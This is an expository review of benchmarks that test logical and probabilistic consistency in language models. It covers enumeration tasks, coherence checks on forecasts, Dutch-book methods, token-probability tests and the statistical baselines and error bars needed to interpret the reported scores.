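The detailed results aren't usable for a harder version of the discriminative task, in which the consistent and inconsistent labellings differ by a single label. Some of the printed accuracies are above 100%. In every row, accuracy is 0.9 times the overall figure on consistent labellings and 1.1 times the overall figure on inconsistent ones, and each extra statement adds 0.05 points. Separate measurements wouldn't follow such a regular pattern.

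### Listing every possibility

On the enumerative task, GPT-5 averaged 34% exact accuracy when the prompt included three worked examples with their reasoning, and 29% with no examples. Grok 4 Fast came second with 12%, and no other model averaged more than 8%.

The task is harder partly because each question requires many judgments. A set of five statements has 32 possible labellings, and one mistake makes the whole list wrong. The next table compares GPT-5's scores on the two tasks, with worked examples and reasoning in both cases. The last column shows how often the whole list would be right if GPT-5 judged each labelling separately, at its error rate on the discriminative task.

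| Statements | Labellings | One labelling right (%) | Whole list right (%) | Whole list expected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 93.2 | 41.3 | 75 |
| 3 | 8 | 92.4 | 50.5 | 53 |
| 4 | 16 | 93.0 | 29.9 | 31 |
| 5 | 32 | 89.7 | 15.5 | 3 |

For three and four statements, GPT-5 did about as well as its ordinary error rate would predict, so those low scores aren't evidence of a separate weakness. This calculation is rough because a model's errors on related labellings aren't independent, but it suggests that GPT-5 should have done best on two statements. Instead, it did worse on two than on three, even though 98% of its replies were in the right format.

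Other models scored too low for weak logic to be the only cause. Chen et al. also give partial credit with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of listed labellings that are correct with the share of correct labellings that are listed. A program that always listed all four labellings of two statements would get at least 0.40. DeepSeek-R1 got about 0.11, although it judged single labellings correctly about 90% of the time. For Grok 4 Fast, the share of exactly correct lists (20.4%) was higher than the share of lists in the right format (13.3%). The scoring program probably misread some replies.

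A little training makes a large difference on the enumerative task. Chen et al. trained a small model, Llama-3-8B, on 1,000 enumerative examples, which takes about four hours on one chip. Its exact accuracy averaged 18%, higher than any model in the main test except GPT-5. But it averaged 49.5% on the discriminative task, no better than guessing. Chen et al. conclude that the main obstacle is the models' limited reasoning ability. However, the trained model can't reliably judge a single labelling, so its success at listing them suggests that familiarity with the task matters a great deal.

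LLMEval, a team that makes a Chinese logic benchmark, warns that models can do well on questions generated from formulas by memorising the templates. To test for this, Chen et al. had GPT-4o rewrite 1,000 sets of statements in more natural English. They report almost no drop for large models, but GPT-5's exact accuracy averaged 18% on the rewritten sets, compared with 29% to 34% on the originals. GPT-4o may also have changed the logic of some statements, which would make the answer key wrong.

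They also filled the same logical structures with common-sense facts or false claims, and again found little difference. This is true of GPT-5, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 on four statements fell from 0.83 with common-sense facts to 0.03 with false claims.

### Have models outgrown the older suites?

Chen et al. say they built LogiConBench because the best models already score above 95% on earlier benchmarks. They support this with a chart of accuracies for models such as GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast. The earlier benchmarks they discuss include BeliefBank, the fact-checking datasets of Ghosh et al., and EntailmentBank, a set of 1,840 questions with step-by-step proofs written by experts.

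The closest predecessors are Set-SNLI and Set-LConVQA, which Song, Son and Lee released in 2025 with a combined 13,779 examples. A model has to decide whether a whole set of sentences is consistent and identify any that cause a conflict. Set-SNLI builds on a natural language inference dataset, and Set-LConVQA builds on related questions and answers about images.

Ghosh et al. reported in 2025 that existing models lacked logical consistency, especially on complex claims. That finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the chart, because Ghosh et al. tested older models and measured consistency, while the chart shows accuracy. A model can be accurate and still contradict itself often, as GPT-5.4-mini did on CRTBench. The chart therefore suggests that the older suites no longer separate the best models by accuracy, but it doesn't show that those models have stopped contradicting themselves. By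 the same standard, LogiConBench's discriminative task was almost saturated when it came out, since Grok 4 Fast reached 95.7% on problems with two and three statements when given worked examples.

Models still struggle when there are many more statements to reconcile. *SATBench* (2025) turns logical formulas into 2,100 puzzles and tests whether models can tell if all the conditions in each puzzle can be met together. To prove that a puzzle has no solution, a model must rule out every arrangement, whereas one working arrangement is enough to prove that a solution exists. o4-mini, the best model on CRTBench, got 65.0% on the hard puzzles with no solution, compared with 50% for guessing.

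*QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a related task. A program generates rules and facts as premises, and the model labels a conclusion true, false or unknown. Suppose every baker is a singer and every singer is tall or rich. If Ann is a baker who isn't rich, "Ann is tall" must be true, and "Ann is not tall" is false because it can't be true together with the premises. If we know only that Ann is a baker, "Ann is tall" is unknown, because both it and its negation fit the premises.

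The program controls the number of reasoning steps (5 to 20), extra "and" and "or" branches (5 to 20) and irrelevant rules (0 to 20). Zheng and colleagues used it to make 2,880 problems on four topics. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate of the eight models. Across the models, accuracy fell as the problems gained steps and branches, and it was lower when the right answer was "false" or "unknown" than when it was "true". Accuracy also varied between topics, even when the logic was the same.

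A language model writes the English version of each problem, which allows more varied wording than templates but can introduce mistakes. To catch them, Zheng and colleagues have a language model translate the text back into formulas and use a theorem prover to check that the formulas still give the intended answer. They repeat the process until the answer matches. Since there are only three possible answers, a faulty translation can still pass by chance, so some problems may be easier or harder than their settings indicate.

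## Do a model's probabilities fit together?

The benchmarks so far let a model answer yes, no or, at most, "unknown". Forecasts need finer answers. If a model puts a party's chance of winning the next election at 60%, nobody can mark that answer until after the vote. A tester can still compare it with the model's other forecasts today, because the rules of probability link them:

- P(A) + P(not A) = 1
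- P(A and B) ≤ P(A)
- P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

If a party has a 0.6 chance of winning an election, and a 0.5 chance of raising taxes if it wins, then the chance that it wins and raises taxes has to be 0.3. Rules like this one constrain probabilities as entailment constrains yes-or-no answers, and they hold however the election turns out.

### A sure loss

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 to A and 0.6 to not-A, and will buy or sell bets at its stated probabilities. It buys one ticket that pays $1 if A happens and another that pays $1 if A doesn't, for $0.60 each. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the forecaster spends $1.20, collects $1.00 and loses $0.20 whether or not A happens. A forecaster that gave 0.4 to each would lose by selling the same tickets, taking in $0.80 and paying out $1.00.

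Economists and philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Probabilities are coherent if a single probability distribution fits them all. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities are coherent if and only if no Dutch book against them exists. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, explains why it matters for testing that the theorem holds in both directions: if a search through every combination of bets finds no sure profit, the probabilities are coherent, and no further test of the same answers can show otherwise.

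### Ten checks on forecasts

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) used logical rules to find contradictions in GPT-4's forecasts, a chess engine's evaluations and an AI judge's bail decisions. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for forecasts only.

They started with 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a program generated from news articles. GPT-4o then combined the questions. For example, it would turn "Will the United States pass this law before 2028?" and "Will Canada adopt that policy before 2028?" into a third question asking whether both will happen. A language model scored how relevant the questions in each pair were to each other, to exclude unrelated combinations such as SpaceX's value given Sri Lanka's rice harvest.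 Another check rejected sets without the intended logical form, for instance if the detailed terms of a "negated" question didn't negate the original. The model under test answered each question separately.

To score the answers, Paleka and colleagues needed a measure of how bad a contradiction is. At fixed prices a trader could repeat the winning bets forever, so they imagine a bookmaker whose prices move as people trade. Moving a question's price from f to p earns the trader ln(p/f) dollars if the answer turns out to be yes and ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)) if it turns out to be no. A question whose condition never comes about pays nothing. The arbitrage metric is the largest profit the trader can guarantee:

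V = max over new prices (min over possible outcomes (sum of the trader's gains)).

For the forecaster with 0.6 on both sides, the trader does best by moving both prices to 0.5. The question that comes out yes brings in ln(0.5/0.6) = −0.182, and the one that comes out no brings in ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.223. The guaranteed profit is 0.041. For negation in general, the formula works out to

V = −2 ln(√(P(A) × (1 − P(not A))) + √((1 − P(A)) × P(not A))).

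Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 score about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues chose as the threshold for failure. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 are also 0.1 away from a total of 1, but they score 0.057 because the metric is more sensitive near 0 and 1. That sensitivity seems right for forecasts of rare events, where people would take very different precautions against a 1% chance and an 11% chance.

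A second metric, which they call frequentist, allows for sampling noise. Imagine a forecaster that simulates the world 400 times for each question and reports how often the event occurred. Even with a perfect simulator, its answers for A and not-A would rarely add up to exactly 1. The metric divides the size of the miss by a measure of how much noise to expect:

v = |P(A) + P(not A) − 1| ÷ √(P(A)(1 − P(A)) + P(not A)(1 − P(not A)) + 0.001).

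The 0.001 prevents division by zero. A pair fails if its score is above 0.129, which noise from 400 simulations would exceed about 1% of the time. The forecaster with 0.6 and 0.6 scores 0.29, so that pair fails.

### Do consistent forecasters forecast better?

Paleka and colleagues tested eight models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1, o1-mini and o1-preview. They ran most of the models with and without step-by-step reasoning. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). A lower score is better, and answering 0.5 to every question scores 0.25.

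The table uses the arbitrage metric. The failure rates are for o1-mini on questions from the forecasting sites. A positive correlation means that forecasters with worse violations also had worse Brier scores. The last column shows whether a forecaster that always answers 0.5 would pass.

| Check | Requirement | o1-mini failures (%) | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news | Always 0.5 passes |
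|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58 | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A reworded) | 56 | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) when A implies B | 27 | 0.51 | 0.21 | Yes |
| AndOr | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65 | 0.20 | 0.02 | Yes |
| And | P(A and B) lies between P(A) + P(B) − 1 (or 0) and the smaller of P(A) and P(B) | 24 | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
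| Or | P(A or B) lies between the larger of P(A) and P(B) and their sum (or 1) | 48 | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 60 | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
| Cond | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | 41 | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| CondCond | The same rule for three events | 30 | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
| ExpEvidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 47 | 0.20 | −0.11 | Yes |

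The two checks on chains of conditional probability correlate well with accuracy on both sets of questions, including under the frequentist metric (0.69 to 0.87). Negation, the most obvious check, has a correlation with the wrong sign on the news questions. For all ten checks combined, the correlation is 0.62 on questions from the forecasting sites and 0.49 on the news questions.

Better models could simply be better at both tasks. Paleka and colleagues also correlated the Brier scores with error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and got 0.55 and 0.38. Consistency was therefore a slightly better guide to forecasting accuracy than a standard exam. But the correlations used fewer than fifteen forecasters, several of them the same model with a different prompt, so a small difference means little. All the questions had also resolved by September 2024, within months of being asked, so we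 can only guess whether consistency predicts accuracy on questions that are years away. Paleka and colleagues released 3,000 further checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which will eventually allow a test.

Making a forecaster more consistent doesn't reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer a question and its negation, then replaced its answers with the trader's corrected prices. After four rounds, the average negation violation had fallen from 0.036 to 0.004, but the Brier score had worsened from 0.185 to 0.201 and violations of the Cond rule had doubled. Using the ExpEvidence rule instead improved the Brier score to about 0.17.

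There is some evidence that training a model to forecast makes its probabilities more consistent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes OpenForecaster-8B, a version of the small model Qwen3-8B trained to forecast. On the checks by Paleka and colleagues, its arbitrage violations were 15% lower than the original model's, and 75% lower on the And rule, although it did worse on negation.

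### Searching every bet at once

Each of the ten checks covers only a few questions, so a model could pass them all and still be incoherent over a larger set. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, look for the best Dutch book against all of a model's answers together. They gave fifteen models a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked for the chance that the next return would fall in each of four ranges, and in each combination of two or three of them. They asked each of these 14 questions in a separate conversation, then used a standard optimisation method to find the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked.

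This profit is also the smallest margin within which someone could adjust the answers to make the whole set coherent. The forecaster who gave 0.6 to both A and not-A scores 0.1, because lowering each answer by 0.1 makes them coherent and no smaller margin would. Whatever the true probability of A, at least one of those answers is off by 0.1 or more. The score is therefore a lower bound on the model's largest error, and computing it doesn't require knowing the outcome.

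GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, averaged 0.002, which means its probabilities could be made coherent with adjustments averaging a fifth of a percentage point. Mistral Small 3.2 averaged 0.199 and would need adjustments of about 20 points. Brier scores differed far less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but they ranked the models in largely the same order as coherence did, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Memorization may explain part of this agreement, because several models have training data that runs past the dates in the test, and a model that had memorized a stock's movement would be both accurate and coherent.

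Incoherence grew when the questions were more closely connected. For pairs of stocks, adding questions about their joint returns raised the guaranteed profit by 0.0024, more than GPT-OSS-120B's average on the basic test. Extra questions can never lower the guaranteed profit, but Andrews and Sarkar found the same pattern when they held the number of questions fixed.

### Probabilities read from the next word

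A tester can also read a model's probabilities directly, without asking the model to state them. At each step, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* introduces ModelLog, a framework that treats each prediction as a statement that may be true or false and writes the relations between predictions as logical formulas. Its five sets of tests form a suite called ProbCT. For example, ProbCT looks up the probabilities of "dog" and "mammal" after "A golden retriever is a".

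These raw probabilities are often tiny because the total is spread over many possible words. ModelLog therefore multiplies a word's odds by an estimate of how many continuations are plausible. In the paper's example, a small model gives "airplane" a probability of 0.0055 after "A computer is not an", with about 53 plausible continuations. The example lists an adjusted probability of 0.58, but the formula gives 0.23. A raw probability of 0.0255 would give 0.58, so 0.0055 is probably a misprint.

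ModelLog then treats the separate predictions as independent and calculates the probability that the formula holds. For "if dog, then mammal", this probability is 1 − P(dog) × (1 − P(mammal)). An example passes if the result is higher than it would be for a model that gives every statement a probability of 0.5. The last column shows the range across twelve models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, none larger than 14 billion parameters.

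| Subset | Example | Score to beat | Examples passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If a golden retriever is a dog and every dog is a mammal, a golden retriever is a mammal | 0.875 | 35–81 |
| Forward implication | If a golden retriever is a dog, it is a mammal | 0.75 | 45–83 |
| Negation consistency | A golden retriever either is or is not a dog | 0.5 | 16–23 |
| Entity mutual exclusivity | A golden retriever is either a mammal or a reptile | 0.5 | 49–68 |
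| Spatial mutual exclusivity | Paris is either in Germany or in France | 0.5 | 9–32 |

In the last three subsets, exactly one of two statements should be true, and an example passes only if one probability is above 0.5 and the other is below. The models failed roughly four in five negation examples, which means they rated a word as plausible both with and without "not", or as implausible both times.

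Larger models often did worse on the first two subsets. Gemma's transitivity score fell from 81% for the smallest version to 40% for the largest. One printed example suggests why. After "Ctenocephalides felis is a type of", the smallest Gemma gives "flea" a probability of 0.07 and "insect" 0.78, while the largest gives "flea" 0.83 and "insect" 0.03. The animal is the cat flea, so the larger model gives the better word a high probability but fails because it gives the vaguer one a low probability. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* cautions against concluding that larger models reason worse.

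Some other failures depend on the method. The largest Gemma passed 24% of the spatial examples with the main adjustment, but 44% and 59% with two alternatives. The assumption of independence can also cause failures. For example, it is coherent to give each premise of a transitivity example a probability of 0.7 and its conclusion 0.5, since the premises may be true together as little as 40% of the time. ModelLog would score this at 0.755 and fail it.

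### Stated and token probabilities

Users see a model's stated probabilities and may act on them. A Dutch book against those probabilities therefore matters in practice, because someone who bet according to them could be guaranteed a loss. As Andrews and Sarkar note, it isn't necessarily evidence about beliefs inside the model.

Token probabilities show what a model is likely to write. They come closer to the probability that an answer is right when each possible answer has its own token, as with the letters in a multiple-choice question. Even then, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence often matched actual success rates slightly better than token probabilities, which tended to be higher. Models also often rounded their stated confidence to multiples of 5%, and rounding alone can make probabilities slightly incoherent. For example, three equally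 likely outcomes would each round to 35%, for a total of 105%.

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites earlier studies that favour each method, and reports that the choice of measurement can change which one looks better even when the answers are the same. ProbCT and tests of stated forecasts therefore can't substitute for each other.

### Coherent and uninformative

A forecaster that knows nothing can pass many of these tests. For example, giving 0.5 to both A and not-A is coherent. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that a forecaster that always answers 0.5 would pass some of their checks, and by their rules it passes seven of the ten. It fails But, Cond and CondCond, the three checks that best tracked accuracy on the news questions under the arbitrage metric. Paleka and colleagues expect that passing a wide variety of checks is hard without a consistent picture of the world.

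However, a slightly cleverer forecaster could pass all ten. It would treat every basic question as the toss of a separate fair coin, answering 0.5 to A, 0.25 to "A and B", 0.75 to "A or B" and 0.5 to "B given A". It would have to work out how the questions are logically related, but it would need no knowledge of politics or business. Its Brier score on the basic questions would be 0.25. An overconfident forecaster can also be coherent, such as Andrews and Sarkar's example of one who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

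ModelLog deals with the objection by adjusting the score:

ρ = (S − S₀) ÷ (1 − S₀),

where S is the model's probability of satisfying the rule and S₀ is the result for a model that gives 0.5 to everything. That model gets zero. But so does a model that gives 0.5 to heads and 0.5 to not-heads for a fair coin, which is the correct answer, while one that gives 0.95 and 0.05 gets 0.81. Rewarding confidence makes sense for well-known facts like ProbCT's, but it would be a poor rule for forecasts.

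The objection holds for forecasts. A set of answers can be coherent and still useless, although an incoherent set must contain an error. A coherence score should therefore be paired with an accuracy score as soon as outcomes are known. The risk of useless answers grows if developers train models to be coherent, because giving bland answers is an easy way to be coherent. Paleka and colleagues suggest training against an adversary that picks the checks it expects the model to fail.

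## How much inconsistency would ordinary mistakes produce?

If a benchmark groups questions into sets of five and passes a set only when all five answers are right, a model that answers 98% of questions correctly will still fail about one set in ten, assuming its mistakes are random. Random mistakes alone can therefore produce a large gap between accuracy and set-level consistency. To tell whether a gap reflects anything more, a tester has to calculate how large a gap random mistakes would produce, which depends on how the benchmark scores a set.

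### Three ways to score a question set

- All correct: a set passes if every answer matches the gold label. Gu and Chen score their families this way.
- No contradiction: a set passes if its answers can all be true together, right or wrong. Salla and colleagues use a version of this test that adds the facts of the case.
- Pair agreement: the score is the share of linked pairs of answers that agree. ParaRel scores its paraphrases this way.

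Suppose a tester asks whether a shop is open in four ways: "Is the shop open?", "Is it true that the shop is open?", "Is the shop closed?" and "Is it false that the shop is open?" Each answer implies either that the shop is open or that it's closed. The tester then asks the same four questions about a museum. Both are open.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers on the shop imply | open, open, open, open | closed, closed, closed, closed |
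| Answers on the museum imply | open, open, closed, closed | open, open, open, closed |
| Correct answers | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Sets all correct | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Sets without a contradiction | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Linked pairs that agree | 8 of 12 | 9 of 12 |

Model A scores higher on the all-correct test, the models tie on contradictions, and Model B scores higher on pair agreement. This is because B's four wrong answers about the shop all agree with each other, while A's answers about the museum are evenly split, so four of the six pairs disagree.

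### The baseline for scattered mistakes

Suppose a model answers each question correctly with probability p, and a mistake on one question makes a mistake on the next neither more nor less likely. Then

P(all n answers correct) = pⁿ.

For sets of five, 98% accuracy gives a pass rate of 90%, 95% gives 77% and 90% gives 59%.

Pair agreement needs a different formula. Two yes-or-no answers agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². At 95% accuracy that is 0.905, as *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) calculates for two independent observers in a study of vision models. So 90% agreement between linked answers can be no better than chance. The usual correction is

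κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement),

which gives 0 for independent mistakes and 1 for perfect agreement. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) made an early case for this kind of correction when comparing neural networks with people.

For the no-contradiction test, the baseline depends on how the statements in the set are logically related. Suppose the three rain statements ("If it rains, the ground is wet", "It is raining", "The ground is wet") are all true, and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It fails the all-correct test 27% of the time, but it contradicts itself only when it accepts the first two and rejects the third, which happens 8% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1). Most of its failures on the all-correct test therefore involve no contradiction.

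Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, give a more exact baseline for sets of two. They count every way of distributing a model's correct answers over the pairs, then calculate the share of these arrangements in which the model would pass no more pairs than it actually did. In their example with 100 pairs, one model gets 65% of answers right and passes 45 pairs, which is at least as many as in 93% of the possible arrangements. Another gets 75% right and passes 55 pairs, which is at least as many as in only 37% of arrangements. The second model has better raw scores on both measures, but it passes slightly fewer pairs than the 56% (0.75²) expected by chance at its accuracy.

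Johnson and Marasović also applied the measure to published results. A program that parses sentence grammar was 55.3% accurate but passed only 17.3% of its pairs. If its mistakes had been scattered at random, it would have passed about 31%. They warn that their baseline is calculated as if all questions were equally hard, but real questions vary in difficulty.

### How the published gaps compare

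ConsistencyBench, the benchmark in *Logical Consistency Under Pressure*, averages 3.86 questions per set (1,904 ÷ 493). The best model tested, GPT-4.1, answered 83.0% of questions correctly. If its mistakes were independent of one another, it would get every question right in about 49% of sets (0.83^3.86). The reported pass rate is 46.7%, with a margin of error of about 4 points for 493 sets, so the two figures are compatible.

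That estimate is a rough approximation from the averages in the abstract, and ConsistencyBench's makers don't report it. It assumes that a set passes only if every answer is right, which the abstract doesn't specify. It also assumes sets of equal size and questions of equal difficulty. Size matters little: sets of three and five in equal numbers would pass 48% of the time, against 47% for sets of four. Difficulty matters more, and in both directions:

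- If the model gets half of the sets entirely right and has 66% accuracy on the rest, its average is still 83%, but scattered mistakes would now give a pass rate of 60%.
- If each set of four has three questions at 95% and one at 47%, the average is again 83%, but the pass rate drops to 40%.

The baseline can't explain every result on ConsistencyBench. For one of the eighteen models, the gap between accuracy and consistency reached 57 points. If the questions were equally hard, with an average of 3.86 per set, scattered mistakes could not produce a gap above 46 points at any level of accuracy. Some questions in each set were probably much harder for that model than others. It would be an interesting finding about reasoning if the hard ones were the conclusions that follow from the rest, but an average over whole sets can't show whether they were.

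GPT-4.1's score is near the baseline, which suggests that its mistakes are about as scattered as if it answered each question in isolation. If its answers on each subject reflected a settled view, right or wrong, it would tend to get whole sets right or whole sets wrong, and its consistency would be closer to 83%. The scatter is still a weakness, and it leads to contradictions where the answers are logically connected. But the gap of 36 points isn't evidence of an extra fault in logic on top of the ordinary mistakes.

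CRTBench gives a different picture. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly, and at that rate it would pass 95% of families of five. It passed 60.3%, so mistakes at the base rate can't be the explanation. The rewordings are harder. In a family with a contrapositive, a double negation, an answer-reversing negation and a passive, the rates that Gu and Chen publish imply a pass rate of

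0.989 × (0.724 ÷ 0.989) × (0.846 ÷ 0.989) × (0.946 ÷ 0.989) × (0.987 ÷ 0.989) = 0.59.

The division is needed because Gu and Chen describe each published rate as the share of families with both the base question and the rewording right. This estimate is also an approximation that the paper doesn't make. It assumes that failures on different rewordings are independent and that families are equally hard. It also leaves out families with other rewordings, and including them would bring the estimate to about 62%. Either way, it is close to 60.3%, so the difficulty of the separate rewordings, especially the contrapositive, is enough to account for the score.

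But the description of those rates can't be quite right. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 got 92.9% of base questions right, yet its rate for double negation is 95.4%. Both figures cover all 350 families, and a model can't get both the base question and its double negation right more often than it gets the base question right. The numbers would make sense if the rates count families in which the two answers agree, right or wrong. In that case, CRTBench reports how often the answers to a base question and its rewording agree, alongside how often a model gets every question in a family right, and the estimate for GPT-5.4-mini becomes 57%.

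The same arithmetic fits LogiMed-RoB, the benchmark on flaws in clinical trials. The published averages imply that ten of the 22 questions in an assessment are conditional. Raising a model's success rate on those questions to the tenth power predicts how often it would make no mistake on all ten. The prediction for Gemini 3.1 Pro is 89.35%, and Huang, Tang and colleagues observed 88.99%. For Qwen3 32B, the prediction is 11.90% and the observed rate is 8.80%. Nine of the ten models come within about 3 points of the prediction. The exception is Baichuan M3, with a predicted rate of 54% and an observed rate of 47%.

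Multiplying separate success rates also predicts the result of the step where Gemini lost most of its points, rating the five domains in line with its own answers. The product of its five rates is 47.2%, and the observed rate was 46.75%. Huang, Tang and colleagues call the overall drop a catastrophic "Error Compounding Effect". For Gemini, at least, five separate error rates, one of them above 40%, are enough to produce it.

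### Passing without reading the question

Accuracy benchmarks usually report the score a model would get by guessing. Consistency benchmarks need a similar baseline, but it must also cover simpler strategies, such as always answering "Yes". A model that does this is perfectly consistent if every rewording has the same answer as the base question. Each set therefore needs at least one question that reverses the answer, such as "Is the ground not wet?" when the base question is "Is the ground wet?"

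The table shows how many contradictions some trivial strategies produce on CRTBench's rain family, in which four versions have the answer "Yes" and one has "No". It counts only contradictions among the answers themselves.

| Strategy | All correct (%) | No contradiction (%) | Pairs that agree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "Yes", without the reversing question | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Always "Yes", with the reversing question | 0 | 0 | 60 |
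| Always "Cannot be determined" | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Toss a coin between "Yes" and "No" | 3 | 6 | 50 |

Reversing the question exposes a model that always agrees, but not one that always abstains. Under Gu and Chen's rules, and under the negation rule of Huang, Hou and colleagues, an undetermined answer stays the same when the question is reversed, so abstaining on both questions counts as agreement. On the all-correct test, a model that always abstains still passes every family whose gold label is "Cannot be determined".

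One reversing question isn't always enough, either. A program could count the word "not" in each question and answer "Yes" if the count is even and "No" if it is odd. It would pass the whole rain family without using the meaning of the words. It would fail CRTBench's family about cats, where "If someone claimed cats are not mammals, would that claim be incorrect?" contains one "not" and has the answer "Yes". It would also fail if the test included base questions whose answer is "No".

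*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) rescales each of its consistency tests so that 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model that answers at random should therefore score about 0. A model that always gives the same answer can still score high, so a benchmark should also publish the scores for always answering "yes" and always answering "unknown".

### Why five questions are worth fewer than five

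CRTBench's 1,750 questions come in families of five about the same facts. A single mistake about those facts may lead a model to get several of the five wrong. The usual margin of error is calculated as if every question were independent, so it is too small.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which social scientists developed for data that come in groups. (The standard error measures how far a score would typically move if the testers drew new questions, and the usual margin of error is about twice as large.) His formula adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group, which is large if the model tends to get both right or both wrong. When all groups have m questions and any two questions in a group have the same correlation ρ, the formula multiplies the variance by

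design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With families of five and an assumed correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 1,750 questions measure accuracy as precisely as 583 independent ones would. For a model with 90% accuracy, the margin of error grows from 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points. With a correlation of 1, the effective number of questions would be 350, one per family.

On real benchmarks, Miller found clustered standard errors that were 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 times the usual ones. The 1.88 figure is for MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems translated into several languages. Its 2,500 questions give about as much precision as 700 independent questions would.

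The correlation between mistakes (ρ) also affects how a model compares with the baseline, which assumes mistakes are independent. If ρ is zero, the baseline holds and each question provides independent evidence. If mistakes cluster in the same sets, more sets pass than the baseline predicts, and each question provides less evidence.

The margin of error for a set-level score should be based on the number of sets. Gu and Chen do this correctly, using 350 families to give GPT-5.4-mini's 60.3% a margin of 5.1 points. But each of their categories has only 50 families, and the usual formula is unreliable with so few. GPT-5.4 passed all 50 De Morgan families, for which the formula gives a margin of zero, yet a model with a true pass rate of 95% would also pass all 50 about 8% of the time. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that such formulas are unsuitable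 for fewer than a few hundred data points.

Testers can compare models more precisely by looking at the difference on each question or set, because models tend to do badly on the same ones. Small gaps still need large benchmarks. Using invented but reasonable numbers, Miller calculates that a benchmark needs 969 independent questions to detect a 3-point difference four times out of five. CRTBench has 350 families and ConsistencyBench has 493 sets, so the 1.2-point gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini with high reasoning effort on CRTBench is very weak evidence of a real difference. The software library *evalci* (2026) does these calculations, including clustering and paired comparisons.

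### Chance answers and stable contradictions

A model that picks its words partly at random can also contradict itself by chance. Tang (2026) measured this in *BrainBench* with 100 brainteasers, such as whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an office across the street. Tang asked each question several times and reported the share that a model got right in every run. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking had 80.3% accuracy and got 74.0% of questions right every time. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 74.3% accuracy and got 58.0% right every time. Tang calls this second score consistency, but it measures repeatability because the question never changes.

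Tang takes the gap between the scores as a sign of random reasoning, but the baseline suggests that much of the error is stable across runs. The paper mentions ten runs per question, but its totals are out of 300, which fits three runs per question. If Opus were equally likely to answer every question correctly, it would get all three runs right on 52% of them (0.803³), well below the observed 74%. Its mistakes must be concentrated on particular questions, and all eight models got three of the questions wrong in every run. The score also depends on the number of runs, since each extra run is another chance to make a mistake.

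For linked questions, a tester can separate chance from contradiction by checking whether a model's answers differ more often when a question is reworded than when it is repeated. Suppose one model outputs "Yes" to a question 55% of the time and to an equivalent rewording 45% of the time, while another outputs "Yes" 95% and 5% of the time. If each answer is independent, the first model's answers will differ about half the time in both tests. The second model's answers will differ about 10% of the time when the question is repeated and about 90% of the time when it is reworded.

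| | Undecided model | Contradictory model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of "Yes" to the question | 55% | 95% |
| Chance of "Yes" to the rewording | 45% | 5% |
| Same question twice: answers differ | 49.5% | 9.5% |
| Question and rewording: answers differ | 50.5% | 90.5% |
| Temperature zero: answers differ | 100% | 100% |

An undecided model contradicts itself almost as often when a question is repeated word for word as when it is reworded, so the rewording has hardly any effect. A model with a stable contradiction consistently gives one answer to the original wording and a conflicting answer to the new one. At temperature zero, where a model always gives its most likely answer, the two models look identical.

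Many testers set the temperature to zero to remove chance, which may be a mistake when they want to measure everyday behaviour. Miller advises against it unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. In one of his examples, a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Temperature zero turns each chance into a fixed right or wrong answer, which triples the variance between questions. He recommends averaging several answers to each question or, where the model answers without writing out its reasoning, using the probability of the correct token. Extra runs reduce only the noise from sampling, so they can't make up for having too few questions.

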